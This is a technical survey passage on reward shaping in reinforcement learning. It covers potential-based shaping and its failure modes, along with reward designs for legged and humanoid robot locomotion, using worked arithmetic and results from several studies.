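
With a perfect potential, the best actions earn zero and all others earn less. If the agent's value estimates start at 1, even the best action earns less than estimated at first, and the agent has to try every action, possibly many times. If they start at −1, a mediocre action can earn more than estimated, and the agent may keep choosing it.

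Their remedy is to shift the potential. Adding b/(γ − 1) to Φ everywhere except at endings changes the reward for every ordinary step by b. The designer chooses

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

where Q₀ is the initial estimate and r is the task's usual reward per step. An action that raises the potential by enough then looks better than expected on the first try, and one that lowers it looks worse.

The shift has a drawback at the endings, where the potential must remain zero. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, Q₀ = 0 and γ = 0.95. Then b = 1 and the shift is −20, so a step into any ending earns a reward of about 20. In some of Müller and Kudenko's runs on a grid task with these rewards, the agent learned very quickly. In others, it kept returning to a place where the time limit had once stopped it, because training had treated the time limit as an ending.

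Changing the potential's scale also has limits. Suppose ordinary steps give no reward, reaching the goal gives 1, the potential is 0 at terminal states, and the agent's value estimates start at zero. If the potential just before the goal is 5, the agent's first arrival earns 1 − 5 = −4, so reaching the goal looks very bad. If the potential is negative, reaching any terminal state looks good, even a fatal one. The potential has to stay between 0 and 1 to avoid both problems.

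Discounting can also give small steps a reward with the wrong sign. At γ = 0.99, a robot that advances from a potential of 100 to 100.5 earns 0.99 × 100.5 − 100, or about −0.5, despite making progress. A robot that retreats from a potential of −100 to −100.5 earns about +0.5. The total over the whole path is still correct, but an agent that has just started learning responds to the individual rewards.

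Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem by using an exponential potential, 32 raised to the power of a progress measure that runs from 0 to 1. With the right shift and γ = 0.99, any step that covers more than about 0.3% of the range earns a positive reward, wherever the agent is.

One of their tests uses speed, a measure of activity, as a potential. In Mountain Car, a weak car must swing back and forth in a valley to build enough momentum to climb out. If speed were rewarded directly, the car could keep collecting reward by swinging forever. With speed as the potential, the car gains reward for speeding up and loses it for slowing down. Each step in this task gives a reward of −1, so the formula gives a suggested shift of about b = 1. Of the values tried, only b = 0 and b = 1 produced agents that reliably solved the task, and b = 1 produced the best ones.

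### Potentials over actions and over time

Some advice concerns actions, such as "turn left here", so researchers extended the potential to Φ(s, a), where a is the action. The shaping reward is then γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. The potential terms still cancel when the rewards are summed, but the Q-values shift by a different amount for each action, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions.

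Suppose the true value of going left is 1 and of going right is 2, and the advice assigns a potential of 0 to left and 5 to right. After training, the learned values are 1 for left and 2 − 5 = −3 for right. An agent that picks the action with the higher learned value goes left, even though right is better and the advice favors it. Adding the potentials back to the learned values restores 1 and 2.

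Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed turning any advice into a potential that the agent learns during training, and argued that this correction was unnecessary if the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed that the method can change the optimal policy even then. They worked out the missing correction, but good advice no longer sped up learning once it was applied. Their alternative doesn't use potentials. It lets the advice influence the agent's choices directly at first, then fades that influence to zero.

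Potentials may also change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving the potentials it gets from a model that reads images and text. The amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state has to match the amount credited when it arrived. If a state had a potential of 2 on arrival and the program subtracts an updated value of 5 on leaving, the agent loses 3 only because the potential was updated.

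### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem says that shaping preserves the optimal policies under the original reward, whether or not that reward describes what the designer wants. If the original reward in a football task includes a bonus for touching the ball, no potential will remove the incentive to stay beside it. If a delivery task counts a thrown package as delivered, throwing remains as good a policy as it was without shaping.

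The theorem also concerns which policies are optimal, and training may not find one. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes whether the shaped task has the same solution from whether it is easier to solve, and finds much less theory about the second. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow by steering the agent away from the useful parts of a task.

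Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured some of these effects. Their agent crosses a 9 × 9 grid to the opposite corner through a single gap, either in a wall or in a line of lava. Stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. The agent sees only the nearest 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 squares and has no memory. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Distance is measured either in a straight line or along the shortest walkable path. They trained each version in ten runs of 3 million steps.

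The paper also tested a one-sided bonus that used the same straight-line distance. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned either task, and the trained agents looped in almost every test. By the paper's calculation, stepping back and forth between two squares forever earned a reward of about 2, while reaching the goal earned at most 1.

The potential-based versions had a different problem with lava. All potentials were negative except at the end of an episode, where the potential was zero. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava therefore earned a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying earns no more shaping reward than reaching the goal, so avoiding the lava is still the best policy, but an agent early in training hasn't learned this yet. With the wider view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava under the straight-line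 potential, compared with 29% under the shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping. For a real robot, early deaths would matter however good the final policy was.

The quality of the potential strongly affected final success. In the lava task with the wider view, final success averaged 93% with the shortest-path potential, 76% without shaping and 61% with the straight-line potential. The straight line often points at the lava instead of the gap. With only ten runs each, however, the difference between the straight-line potential and no shaping could be due to chance.

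A good potential didn't always help, either. In the wall task with the narrower view, 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned and got stuck in loops, while every run without shaping succeeded. One possible cause was the reward for standing still. When Φ is negative, staying in place earns −(1 − γ)Φ, a small positive amount at every step. In the failed runs, an episode that ran out of time collected about 2.6 points before discounting, while one that reached the goal collected about 2.1.

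Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential, so that the agent lost reward when it stood still. Two of ten runs still failed. They suggest that an agent with a narrow view may be unable to learn the shifted values, or that the program's automatic rescaling of rewards may have caused the failures, but they tested neither.

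## Legged locomotion: speed, commands and effort

The simulated cheetah's reward, velocity along a fixed direction in the world, is the standard way to teach a simulated robot to run. If x is the robot's position along that direction and Δt the length of a time step, velocity times Δt adds up over n steps to the net displacement:

v₁Δt + v₂Δt + … + vₙΔt = (x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₁) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) = xₙ − x₀

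Apart from the missing γ, this is potential-based shaping with position as the potential.

The Farama Foundation, which maintains the Gymnasium tasks, uses the same reward for Ant, a simulated robot with four legs. An ant that walks forward at 1 metre per second for 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds covers 50 metres and earns 1,000 points. By default, the foundation also gives the ant 1 point for every step it stays healthy and subtracts penalties for motor commands and contact forces. An ant that walks complete laps of a circle for the same time gets 1,000 points for staying healthy, minus the penalties, and no net reward for its speed.

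### When "forward" turns with the robot

Many walking robots earn reward for velocity in their own frame, meaning the part of their motion that points the way they are facing. If the robot faces at an angle θ to the x axis, its forward velocity on level ground is

vₓ cos θ + v_y sin θ

Because θ changes whenever the robot turns, these values don't add up to a difference between two positions. A robot can therefore collect the reward forever by running laps, as in the earlier example of the 10-metre circle.

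Designers have practical reasons for measuring velocity in the robot's own frame. The four-legged robot in *A Walk in the Park* trained on a lawn, a layer of bark and a hiking trail, with no outside system to track its position, so it estimated its velocity from its accelerometer and the movement of its legs. People also picked it up and turned it when it was about to leave the training area. If it had been rewarded for going east, it would then have had to walk backwards or turn round to keep receiving the reward.

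However, the robot's forward direction tilts as well as turns with its body, so diving onto its head earned reward. When the robot's nose points 30 degrees down, half of its falling speed counts as forward velocity. The researchers fixed this by projecting the forward velocity onto the ground, so that falling no longer counted.

The projection doesn't remove the incentive to circle, because the robot's heading along the ground still changes as it turns. The reward includes a penalty of 0.1 times the square of the yaw rate (the robot's turning speed in radians per second). A robot circling at 1 metre per second with a radius of half a metre would lose 0.4 per step, out of a maximum reward of 1. At 2 metres per second and a radius of 10 metres, it would lose only 0.004. The penalty therefore discourages spinning but barely discourages wide circles. The paper reports no circling, perhaps because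 walking straight was just as rewarding and no harder.

The same reward also limits the benefit of speed. The robot earns the full reward of 1 at any speed from the target to twice the target, and less outside that range. Standing still earns 0.5 under the printed formula, but the robot learned to walk on each of the five surfaces in about 20 minutes.

### Following a command

A robot that people steer has to move at whatever speed they ask for, and stop when they ask it to. Training programs therefore give it random commands and reward it for matching them. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, use a typical formula:

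r = exp(−|v − c|² / σ)

Here v is the robot's horizontal velocity, c is the commanded velocity, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls from 1 at a perfect match towards 0 as the error grows. A second term of the same form compares the robot's yaw rate with a commanded yaw rate. With σ = 0.5 and a command of 1 metre per second, a robot walking at 0.9 metres per second receives a reward of 0.98, one walking at 0.5 receives 0.61, and one standing still receives 0.14.

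A reward for matching a commanded velocity is activity-based, since a robot that walks for an hour earns more than one that walks for a minute, wherever it ends up. That is sensible when motion is the task. If the command combines a forward speed with a steady turn, for example, the robot is supposed to walk in a circle. It can't earn more by exceeding the commanded speed.

Displacement would be a worse measure here. A robot commanded to move at 1 metre per second for ten seconds could stand still for five seconds and then run at 2 metres per second. It would cover the right distance, so a displacement reward would give it the full reward. The tracking reward would give it only 0.14 at every step, because its speed is always wrong by 1 metre per second.

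Tracking has the opposite weakness, because small errors add up. If the command is to walk straight and the robot turns at 0.05 radians per second, it loses only 0.5% of the turning reward at σ = 0.5, but after 30 seconds it faces 86 degrees away from its original direction. Whoever sends the commands has to notice and correct this. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) adds a penalty for turning that applies only when the commanded yaw rate is below 0.1 radians per second.

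The choice of σ also matters. When the commanded speed is 3.5 metres per second, a robot early in training that moves at 1 metre per second earns about 0.000004, barely more than it would for standing still. When the commanded speed is 0.3 metres per second, standing still earns 0.84, so walking can add very little.

### Effort and the policy that stands still

A robot can match its command with violent movements that would wear out a real machine, so designers usually subtract a penalty for effort from the reward. The penalty may depend on the motors' torque (turning force), energy use, joint speed or how abruptly the motor commands change. For four-legged robots, *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) uses weights of 0.0005 for torque and 0.015 for joint speed, compared with 5 for matching the commanded velocity.

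An effort penalty is a reward for activity with a minus sign. A robot can't profit from it by going round in a loop, but it can avoid most of the penalty by not moving. If w is the weight on command tracking, walking at exactly the commanded speed c is better than standing still only if

w(1 − exp(−c²/σ)) > the extra cost of effort per step

For the humanoid in Jeon and colleagues' benchmark, w is 10 and σ is 0.5, so at a command of 0.5 metres per second walking gains about 3.9 per step over standing still. Their torque penalty is 0.0001 times the sum of the squared torques. If standing took no torque, walking would have to take about 62 newton-metres in each of the ten leg joints for the penalty to cancel that gain. With a penalty ten times as large, 20 newton-metres would be enough.

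This comparison assumes that the robot already walks well. An untrained robot incurs the effort penalty from the first step but hasn't yet learned to earn the tracking reward, so standing still can score higher than trying to walk, even when the condition holds. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends starting with an effort weight of 0 and raising it as needed.

Heavy penalties can also make falling over more rewarding than staying upright, as in the bicycle task. A survival bonus large enough to prevent this also rewards standing still.

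### Paid to stand in the prosthetics challenge

*Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (Kidziński, Ong and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest in which teams trained a simulated person with a prosthetic leg to walk at a requested velocity. In the second round, each step earned 10 points minus the squared velocity error and a small effort penalty. An episode lasted 1,000 steps unless the person fell.

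The first requested speed was 1.25 metres per second, so standing still earned 10 − 1.25², about 8.44 points per step. Walking perfectly earned at most 10 points per step. If the requested speed stayed the same, a perfect walker would have to stay upright for 844 steps to match one that stood still for the whole episode.

The main cause of this was the base reward of 10, which was large compared with the penalty for the wrong speed. In the first round, the reward had been 9 minus the squared difference from 3 metres per second, so standing still had earned zero. The effort penalty contributed little, since it came to only 0.019 points per step even with all 19 muscles fully active.

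Several competitors reported agents that stood still, and teams changed the training reward in different ways. The table compares these rewards for a requested speed (c) of 1.25 metres per second, ignoring effort, with e as the velocity error. The last column shows how long a perfect walker must stay up to earn the same total reward as an agent that stands still for 1,000 steps.

| Reward per step | Standing still | Perfect walking | Steps needed |
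|---|---|---|---|
| Official: 10 − e² | 8.44 | 10 | 844 |
| 10 − 8e², penalty capped at 12 | −2 | 10 | Any |
| 2 − e² | 0.44 | 2 | 219 |
| 10 / (1 + e²) | 3.90 | 10 | 390 |
| 1 − e²/c² | 0 | 1 | Any |

Mattias Ljungström, who finished fourth, used the capped penalty. Jeremy Watson cut the base reward to 2 so that standing still would earn a negative reward, but by this arithmetic the reward is negative only when the requested speed is above 1.41 metres per second. The sixth-placed team used the last formula for the first seven hours of training because it was less punishing for beginners. Another advantage of dividing by c² is that standing still earns zero at any nonzero requested speed.

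Another competitor, Lance Rane, started episodes at random points in a recorded human stride, and the agents learned to walk. Without those starts, they scored fairly well by staying still.

The following year's contest used a model of a healthy adult. *Distributed Soft Actor-Critic with Multivariate Reward Representation and Knowledge Distillation* (Akimov, 2019) reports that the agents "refused to move" early in training, so Akimov added a bonus equal to the body's speed in any direction. An agent could collect this pure activity reward by running in circles, but the aim at this stage was only to get it moving.

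Once the agent could move, Akimov multiplied the bonus by the cosine of the angle between the agent's velocity and the target velocity. Moving in the target direction earned the full bonus, moving sideways earned nothing, and moving the opposite way lost points. For a fixed target direction, this equals velocity along a world axis, so it adds up to displacement along that axis.

The bonus alone didn't solve the problem quickly. Akimov's main agent estimated the future value of each reward term separately and started learning to move at once. A comparison agent with the same rewards, including the bonus, estimated only their total and spent its first 30 hours learning to stand with minimal effort. The main agent later had trouble stopping, and it needed another 160 hours of training to learn to stand well at a target, which the hardest version of the task required.

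In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026), an AI coding agent ran more than 70 experiments on a simulated four-legged robot, adjusting the rewards between them. Very heavy penalties on posture and contact forces produced what the paper calls "dead policies", whose robots fell in every episode. With moderate penalties, the outcome also depended on the learning method. On the same terrain and with the same rewards, one method produced a robot that walked and another produced a robot that survived by standing still.

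A higher total reward did not always mean better walking. When the coding agent raised the tracking weights in its best configuration, the larger weights increased the mean reward from 153 to 174, even though the velocity error also rose, from 0.263 to 0.282.

### The MIT Humanoid benchmark

Jeon and colleagues tested whether potential-based shaping helps with a complex walking robot. They trained a simulated MIT Humanoid to run at commanded speeds. Its arms were fixed, and the policy controlled ten leg joints 100 times a second. They compared three sets of rewards.

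The baseline set rewarded the robot for matching the commanded velocity and yaw rate. It also had small penalties for torque, abrupt motor commands and joints near their limits, and a penalty of 100 for events such as tipping too far or colliding with itself. The second set added direct shaping, which rewarded an upright torso, a body height near 0.6 metres, and symmetrical, untwisted legs at every step. The third set used these posture scores as potentials.

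They trained each version ten times, with 4,096 simulated robots learning at once, and training converged within about 30 minutes. They compared the versions on the baseline rewards alone, so that the shaping rewards couldn't inflate the scores.

All three versions performed similarly. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and finished with a slightly higher score, but Jeon and colleagues call the improvement marginal. Its ten runs also varied less (a variance of 0.946, against 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline). With ten runs each, a twofold difference in variance could easily be chance, since a standard test would need a ratio of about four for significance at the 5% level.

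The gaits differed more. Robots trained with only the baseline rewards ran with their legs turned inward and often ended their episodes early in fast turns. Both kinds of posture reward corrected the legs. The robot trained with direct shaping followed the commanded speed most closely but had the lowest overall baseline score. It also stayed close to the requested height of 0.6 metres, averaging 0.596 metres. The robot trained with potential-based shaping ran at 0.639 metres, so the height preference influenced it less.

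Direct and potential-based shaping differed most clearly when Jeon and colleagues changed the weights. They trained with one posture term at a time and varied its weight from a tenth to ten times the tuned value. With heavy direct shaping, the robots kept a good posture but ran worse. Rewarding an upright torso did the most harm, because a runner's torso naturally leans and sways. The potential-based versions were much less sensitive to the weights.

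The size of the rewards explains much of this. At its tuned weight, the direct reward for an upright torso is worth up to 5 points per step, while perfect command tracking is worth 15. At ten times that weight, the upright reward is worth up to 50 points per step, far more than tracking. The potential-based reward can't accumulate in this way because a robot that stays upright can't improve its posture further. Even at ten times its tuned weight of 1, it can change the discounted return by only about 10 points, whereas perfect tracking can contribute up to 1,500 at the training discount factor of 0.99.

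Jeon and colleagues trained with a discount of 0.99 but set γ = 1 in the shaping term, because using 0.99 in both made learning unstable. They acknowledge that shaping is then no longer guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. The mismatch leaves a small reward for holding a good posture, but at these weights it is far smaller than the reward for running. With γ = 0.99 in the shaping term, a perfectly upright robot would have lost 0.01 points at every step.

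The potentials in this benchmark measured posture, and all three versions still rewarded the robot at every step for matching its command. The results therefore support using potentials for secondary aims such as standing upright. They don't show whether robots would learn to run better with a reward for distance covered than with a reward for speed.

### Locomotion rewards in 2025 and 2026

Command tracking is still a standard reward for walking robots. It is the locomotion task included in *mjlab* (2026), a software framework for robot learning, and the main reward in *FORGE* (2026), which trains agile humanoids. In *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026), a humanoid switches between standing, walking and running as its commanded speed changes. The robot fell in 21 of 1,024 simulated 30-second tests.

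Some recent work has simplified the reward terms used alongside command tracking. Humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, but *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer than ten. The team trained policies for two types of humanoid robot in simulation, each in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and then ran them on real robots. The reward includes a survival bonus, and the penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to stay upright longer, so early in training it has less reason to avoid moving.

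Seo and colleagues also set the commanded speed to zero 20% of the time, because otherwise the robot tends to keep stepping on the spot. *FORGE* addresses this by rewarding the robot for keeping both feet on the ground when the command is near zero. The reward has to depend on the command because standing still is correct for some commands but not others.

Seo and colleagues found that a discount factor of 0.97 worked well for command tracking. At that setting, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 5%. Such heavy discounting does little harm when the robot can earn reward at every step, but it would leave almost no weight on a single reward for reaching a distant goal.

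A robot can also be rewarded for copying recorded human movement. *OmniRetarget* (2025) does this with only five reward terms, including one for matching the position, orientation and velocity of the body. A robot that stands still while the recorded person walks soon falls behind and loses reward.

Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *STRIDE*, reward acceleration instead of velocity, because a robot's onboard motion sensor measures acceleration directly. A program calculates a goal acceleration g that would bring the robot to its commanded speed. If a is the robot's actual acceleration, after some smoothing, the main reward is proportional to

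a(2g − a)

Standing still gives a = 0 and a reward of zero, while matching the goal gives a reward of g². Rocking back and forth gives a negative total reward if g stays constant. Acceleration times the duration of a time step adds up to the net change in speed, which is zero when the robot returns to its starting speed, so the 2ga terms cancel and only the −a² terms remain. In practice g changes with the robot's estimated speed and past errors, so the cancellation is only approximate.

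A robot walking at a steady speed also has zero acceleration, so a second term rewards it for holding the right speed. This term divides the speed error by the commanded speed. Once the robot should have reached the commanded speed, standing still earns about 2% of the term's maximum at any command. Under Jeon and colleagues' formula, standing still at a command of 0.5 metres per second earns 61% of the maximum.

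In simulation, two humanoid models learned to walk at about 0.5 metres per second from 12 to 14 minutes of experience, in two runs each, and fell about 440 times per run. The simulated sensor had no errors, and Bohlinger and Peters have not yet trained a real robot this way. A real robot would estimate its speed by adding up imperfect measurements of acceleration. The errors would accumulate, so the robot could walk too slowly and still earn the full reward for holding its speed.

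## Paying only for new ground or for arrival

A robot climbing onto a table can't follow a steady velocity command, because it has to stop with its hands on the edge, lift a leg, wait until the leg can bear weight and then push itself up. Wang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, trained the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, to do this on platforms up to 0.8 metres high, about 114% of its leg length. The robot lost reward at every step that didn't take it past its own furthest point, and it was given no target speed.

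### Beating the record

Let xₜ measure how much of the task is done at step t. The training program keeps a record of the best value from earlier in the episode:

x*ₜ = max(x₀, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The reward is 0 if xₜ is strictly greater than x*ₜ, and −1 otherwise. Wang and colleagues call this a ratchet reward. It is a kind of best-so-far reward, which depends on whether the agent has passed its furthest point so far in the episode. On the dithering route from the earlier example, it gives the following rewards:

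| Move | Record before the move | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **−2** |

The direct route 0, 1, 2 has a total of 0. The second move from 0 to 1 only matches the record, so it receives the same penalty as the retreat. Each extra trip back and forth lowers the total by another 2 points.

If the reward is never positive, an agent can score higher by falling early, as in the bicycle task. Wang and colleagues therefore add 15 points for every step the robot survives and subtract 800 if it ends the episode early. For climbing up, the robot loses 4 points at each step in which its lower body doesn't reach a new height, and another 4 if its centre of mass doesn't get further forward than it has been so far. A stuck robot therefore still gains 7 points per step before other penalties. The two progress penalties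 stop once the robot reaches the goal.

The training algorithm also needs the record. It uses a second network, the critic, to estimate the return from each state, and makes an action more likely if the outcome beats the estimate. Suppose the robot is at 0 and has to reach 2. At the start of the episode it can get there without losing anything, but if it has already been to 1 and come back, it must lose 1 point on the way. A critic given only the position can't distinguish these cases. If they are equally common, it will estimate −0.5 for both. The step from 0 to 1 will then beat the estimate in the first case and fall short of it in the second, although it is the right step in both.

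Wang and colleagues solve this by giving the record as an extra input to the critic but not to the policy. Since only training uses the critic, the robot doesn't have to keep a record after training.

### Seven rewards for the same climb

Wang and colleagues tested the reward on the climb-up task in simulation. The platform was between 0.55 and 0.85 metres high, and the robot started 15 to 35 centimetres from it, turned by up to 60 degrees. They also trained policies with six alternatives to the task reward, keeping the same overall weights and training settings. For one alternative, they also made the contact-force penalties ten times smaller. They ran each policy in 1,000 randomized trials.

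| Task reward | What the robot earned reward for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best-so-far | Avoiding the penalty by passing its record | Climbed in 98.8% of trials |
| Velocity | Moving forward at a commanded 0.5 to 1 m/s | Got stuck at the platform edge |
| Curiosity | Reaching unfamiliar states, and being at the goal | Failed to find the sequence of movements |
| Distance | Being near the goal, at every step | Did not combine success with safe forces |
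| Distance, weaker force penalties | The same | Jumped up, with hard impacts and high torques |
| Direction | Moving towards the goal, at any speed | Moved back and forth at the edge |
| Increment | Moving up or forward since the last step | Moved back and forth at the edge |

With the best-so-far reward, the largest contact force in a climb averaged 638 newtons, with a standard deviation of 479. The force penalty starts at 500 newtons and grows exponentially. Its formula gives a penalty of about 3 points per step at 638 newtons and about 147 at 1,000 newtons. A step without progress loses 8 points, so one step at 1,000 newtons is penalized more than 18 steps without progress. The large standard deviation suggests that some climbs still involved impacts well above the average.

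The policy also worked on the real robot, which climbed platforms 0.6 to 0.8 metres high in 44 of 45 attempts. Wang and colleagues did not test the alternative policies on the robot because they considered the impacts too dangerous.

Some alternatives differ from the best-so-far reward in what they measure as well as in how they reward it. The velocity and distance rewards depend only on horizontal movement, so the robot earned nothing for lifting its body. The increment reward uses the same two measurements as the best-so-far reward, which makes it the fairest comparison. Testing one policy in 1,000 trials shows how reliable that policy is, but not how often training would produce one like it.

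### Why the increment policy went back and forth

The main text of *APEX* describes the increment reward as the difference between the previous and current distances to the goal. A signed difference should cancel when the robot moves forward and back, so the robot's cycling is surprising.

The reason is the formula in the appendix, which gives the robot 4 points for each step in which its lower body is higher than one step earlier, and another 4 for each step in which its centre of mass is further forward. The robot loses no points when either moves back. This is the "forward steps alone" reward from the first example, with the further problem that a small movement earns as much as a large one.

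The best way to exploit such a reward is to advance slowly and retreat quickly, and Wang and colleagues saw the robot do this. If it edges forward for nine steps, jumps back on the tenth, and repeats this forever, its return at their discount factor of 0.99 is about 90 times the reward for one forward step, compared with 100 times for advancing at every step. The increment reward also stops at the goal, after which the robot can earn only a bonus for good posture of at most 7 points per step during the last second of the episode.

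By this arithmetic, the cycling earns more than finishing, so further training would probably not have removed it. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call it a local optimum, a behavior better than similar ones but not the best overall.

Discounting can't explain the cycling either. With a signed difference that omits the factor γ, a loop earns a little reward, as in the earlier two-state example, but advancing once and staying there earns more.

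The direction reward penalizes retreat, but a robot can still accumulate reward by moving back and forth. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the robot's velocity and the direction of the goal, so it is +1 when the robot moves straight towards the goal and −1 when it moves straight away, whatever its speed. If the robot takes nine slow steps forward and returns to its starting point in one fast step, it earns a total of +8. The rewards around a loop cancel only if the penalty for retreating is proportional to the ground lost.

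Wang and colleagues cite *Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots* (2023) as one source for their direction reward, but that work uses a different formula:

r = min(v · d, c)

Here v is the robot's velocity, d is a unit vector pointing to the next waypoint, and c is the commanded speed. The reward penalizes a fast retreat more than a slow one, and the cap limits only the reward for moving forward. The robot therefore gains nothing by advancing slowly and retreating quickly, so the failure of the direction reward in *APEX* is not evidence against this one.

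### Creeping and falling

Under Wang and colleagues' reward, any improvement, however small, avoids the penalty. A robot on the line that moves 0.001 per step needs 2,000 steps to reach 2, and its total reward is 0, the same as for the direct route. If the episode ends after 350 steps, the robot has covered only 0.35, but its total is still 0.

Wang and colleagues deliberately ignore the size of the improvement. If larger steps earned more reward, the robot would be encouraged to rush, and the force penalties would have to counteract that. Their reward lets the robot take time to search for a safe sequence of contacts.

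A robot can move slowly without losing reward, but one that holds still loses as much as one that retreats. In a motion-capture recording of a real climb, the robot's torso stopped near the platform edge about one second in, while the robot lifted and placed its leading leg. The torso moved forward again after about 1.2 seconds. During the pause, the robot would have lost the 4 points per step for forward progress, though it could have kept the other 4 by raising its lower body.

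The recording also shows that this policy didn't creep. The posture bonus gives the robot some reason to arrive, since it can earn the bonus only at the goal. Creeping may also be difficult for a real body, because a torso that sways by a few millimetres will often miss a record that is only a fraction of a millimetre ahead. A designer could require a minimum gain at each step, but this would bring back a minimum speed. For example, 1 millimetre per step at 50 steps per second is 5 centimetres per second.

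Another option is to reward the robot in proportion to how far it beats its previous best. Bushuyeu and colleagues do this for climbing the ladder in their light-bulb benchmark, where the robot earns 500 points for each metre it adds to its record height. It earns nothing for climbing the same stretch again, and a robot that creeps until time runs out earns less than one that reaches the top.

However, a robot that falls keeps the reward it has earned. It receives a separate penalty of 200 points, which equals the reward for 0.4 metres of new height. A robot that climbs further than that and then falls therefore scores higher than one that stayed on the ground, though it misses the 500-point weight on success. None of the baseline policies in the paper climbed the ladder, so it isn't clear whether this would cause problems in training.

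Bushuyeu and colleagues rejected this rule for carrying the old bulb to the crate, arguing that a robot could bring the bulb almost all the way, drop it and keep nearly all the credit. But the robot would also keep most of the credit under their signed reward, because the dropped bulb is still close to the crate. The two rules give different totals only if the bulb ends up further from the crate than the closest point it reached, for instance because the robot carries it back.

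### Rewarding arrival

A designer can also ignore the journey and reward the robot only for where it is at the end. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal this way. If d is the distance to the target, T the length of the episode and Tᵣ the length of the period that counts, the task reward is

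r = 1 / (Tᵣ(1 + d²)) if t > T − Tᵣ, and 0 otherwise

Each episode lasted six seconds, and the robot started 1 to 5 metres from the target. Only in the last second did its distance from the target count towards the reward. A robot on the target then earned the full reward, one a metre away earned half, and one 3 metres away earned a tenth. The policy's inputs included the target and the time remaining.

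Any route that reaches the target in time earns the same task reward, so the robot can slow down before a jump, stop at a dangerous spot or walk around an obstacle. Going back and forth takes effort and earns nothing. Penalties for torque and rough movement therefore influence how the robot travels without competing with the task, whereas in velocity tracking they do compete with it. The period that counts towards the reward has to be long enough to make the robot stop in a stable position. If it is too short, the robot learns to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment.

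Rudin and colleagues compared this reward with velocity tracking and with the same position reward given throughout the episode. The table shows the hardest version of each terrain that the policies crossed at least 95% of the time.

| Terrain | Velocity tracking | Position, whole episode | Position, last second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs (height of each step) | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
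| Random steps (height) | ±0.14 m | ±0.16 m | ±0.20 m |
| Obstacles to walk around (length) | 0.35 m | None | 0.85 m |
| Gap (width) | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit (depth) | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The velocity-tracking robot was commanded to move at a constant 1 metre per second, and its trial counted as a success if it covered 4 metres, even if it then crashed. Despite this easier standard, it did worst on gaps and pits, where a steady speed is hardest to keep.

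Comparing the two position rewards is more informative because they differ only in timing. When the reward is given at every step, the best policy is to arrive as soon as possible, and any detour reduces the total reward. Rudin and colleagues found the resulting movements too aggressive to try on the real robot. Wang and colleagues also used a distance reward of the form 1/(1 + d²) at every step, and they too found that it encouraged rushing. Wang and colleagues did not test a position reward limited to the end of the episode, so their experiment doesn't show whether the best-so-far reward is better than rewarding arrival.

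### What arrival rewards need early in training

Because an arrival reward is sparse, Rudin and colleagues add a temporary bonus for moving in the right direction:

r = v · (x* − x) / (|v| |x* − x|)

Here x is the robot's position, v its velocity and x* the target. The same cosine made Wang and colleagues' robot move back and forth. Rudin and colleagues remove it once the task reward reaches half its maximum, so it gets the robot moving but doesn't affect which behavior is best at the end of training.

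Rudin and colleagues also had to stop the robot from waiting. The arrival reward comes at a fixed time, but the robot can choose when to move. Discounting reduces the weight of later effort, so the robot learned to stand still and then run to the target at the last moment. They added a penalty of 1 for moving slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target. A robot could avoid this penalty by pacing in any direction, but pacing would take effort and bring it no closer.

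Training was less stable than with velocity tracking. The critic had to predict a reward that came only at the end, and only if the robot didn't crash first, and changing the random seed could make a run fail. Rudin and colleagues improved stability by collecting more experience for each update and shortening the episodes from 20 seconds to 6. The trained robot jumped a 0.6-metre gap and climbed a 0.55-metre box in real-world tests, though climbing required a motion-capture system to track its position. It learned to walk in only one direction and turned round instead of walking backwards.

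### Later parkour robots

In *ANYmal Parkour*, Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues (2023) used rewards for arrival at two levels. They trained separate policies for walking, jumping, crouching, climbing up and climbing down, and rewarded each for position and heading in the last second of its episode. The reward also includes a directional term, weighted a tenth as much as the position term, and a penalty for waiting. They fixed the robot's tendency to walk in only one direction by adding mirrored copies of its experience to the training data.

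A navigation policy then chooses among these skills five times a second, and its distance penalty applies only at the final step of the episode. On a U-shaped course, where the gap was too wide to jump, the robot first moved away from the goal and went round. A reward for net progress at every step would have penalized the start of this detour, even though the robot would have recovered the loss later. But the arrival reward gave no early guidance, and the robot got stuck in front of large obstacles until Hoeller and colleagues began training with nearby targets and gradually moved them further away.

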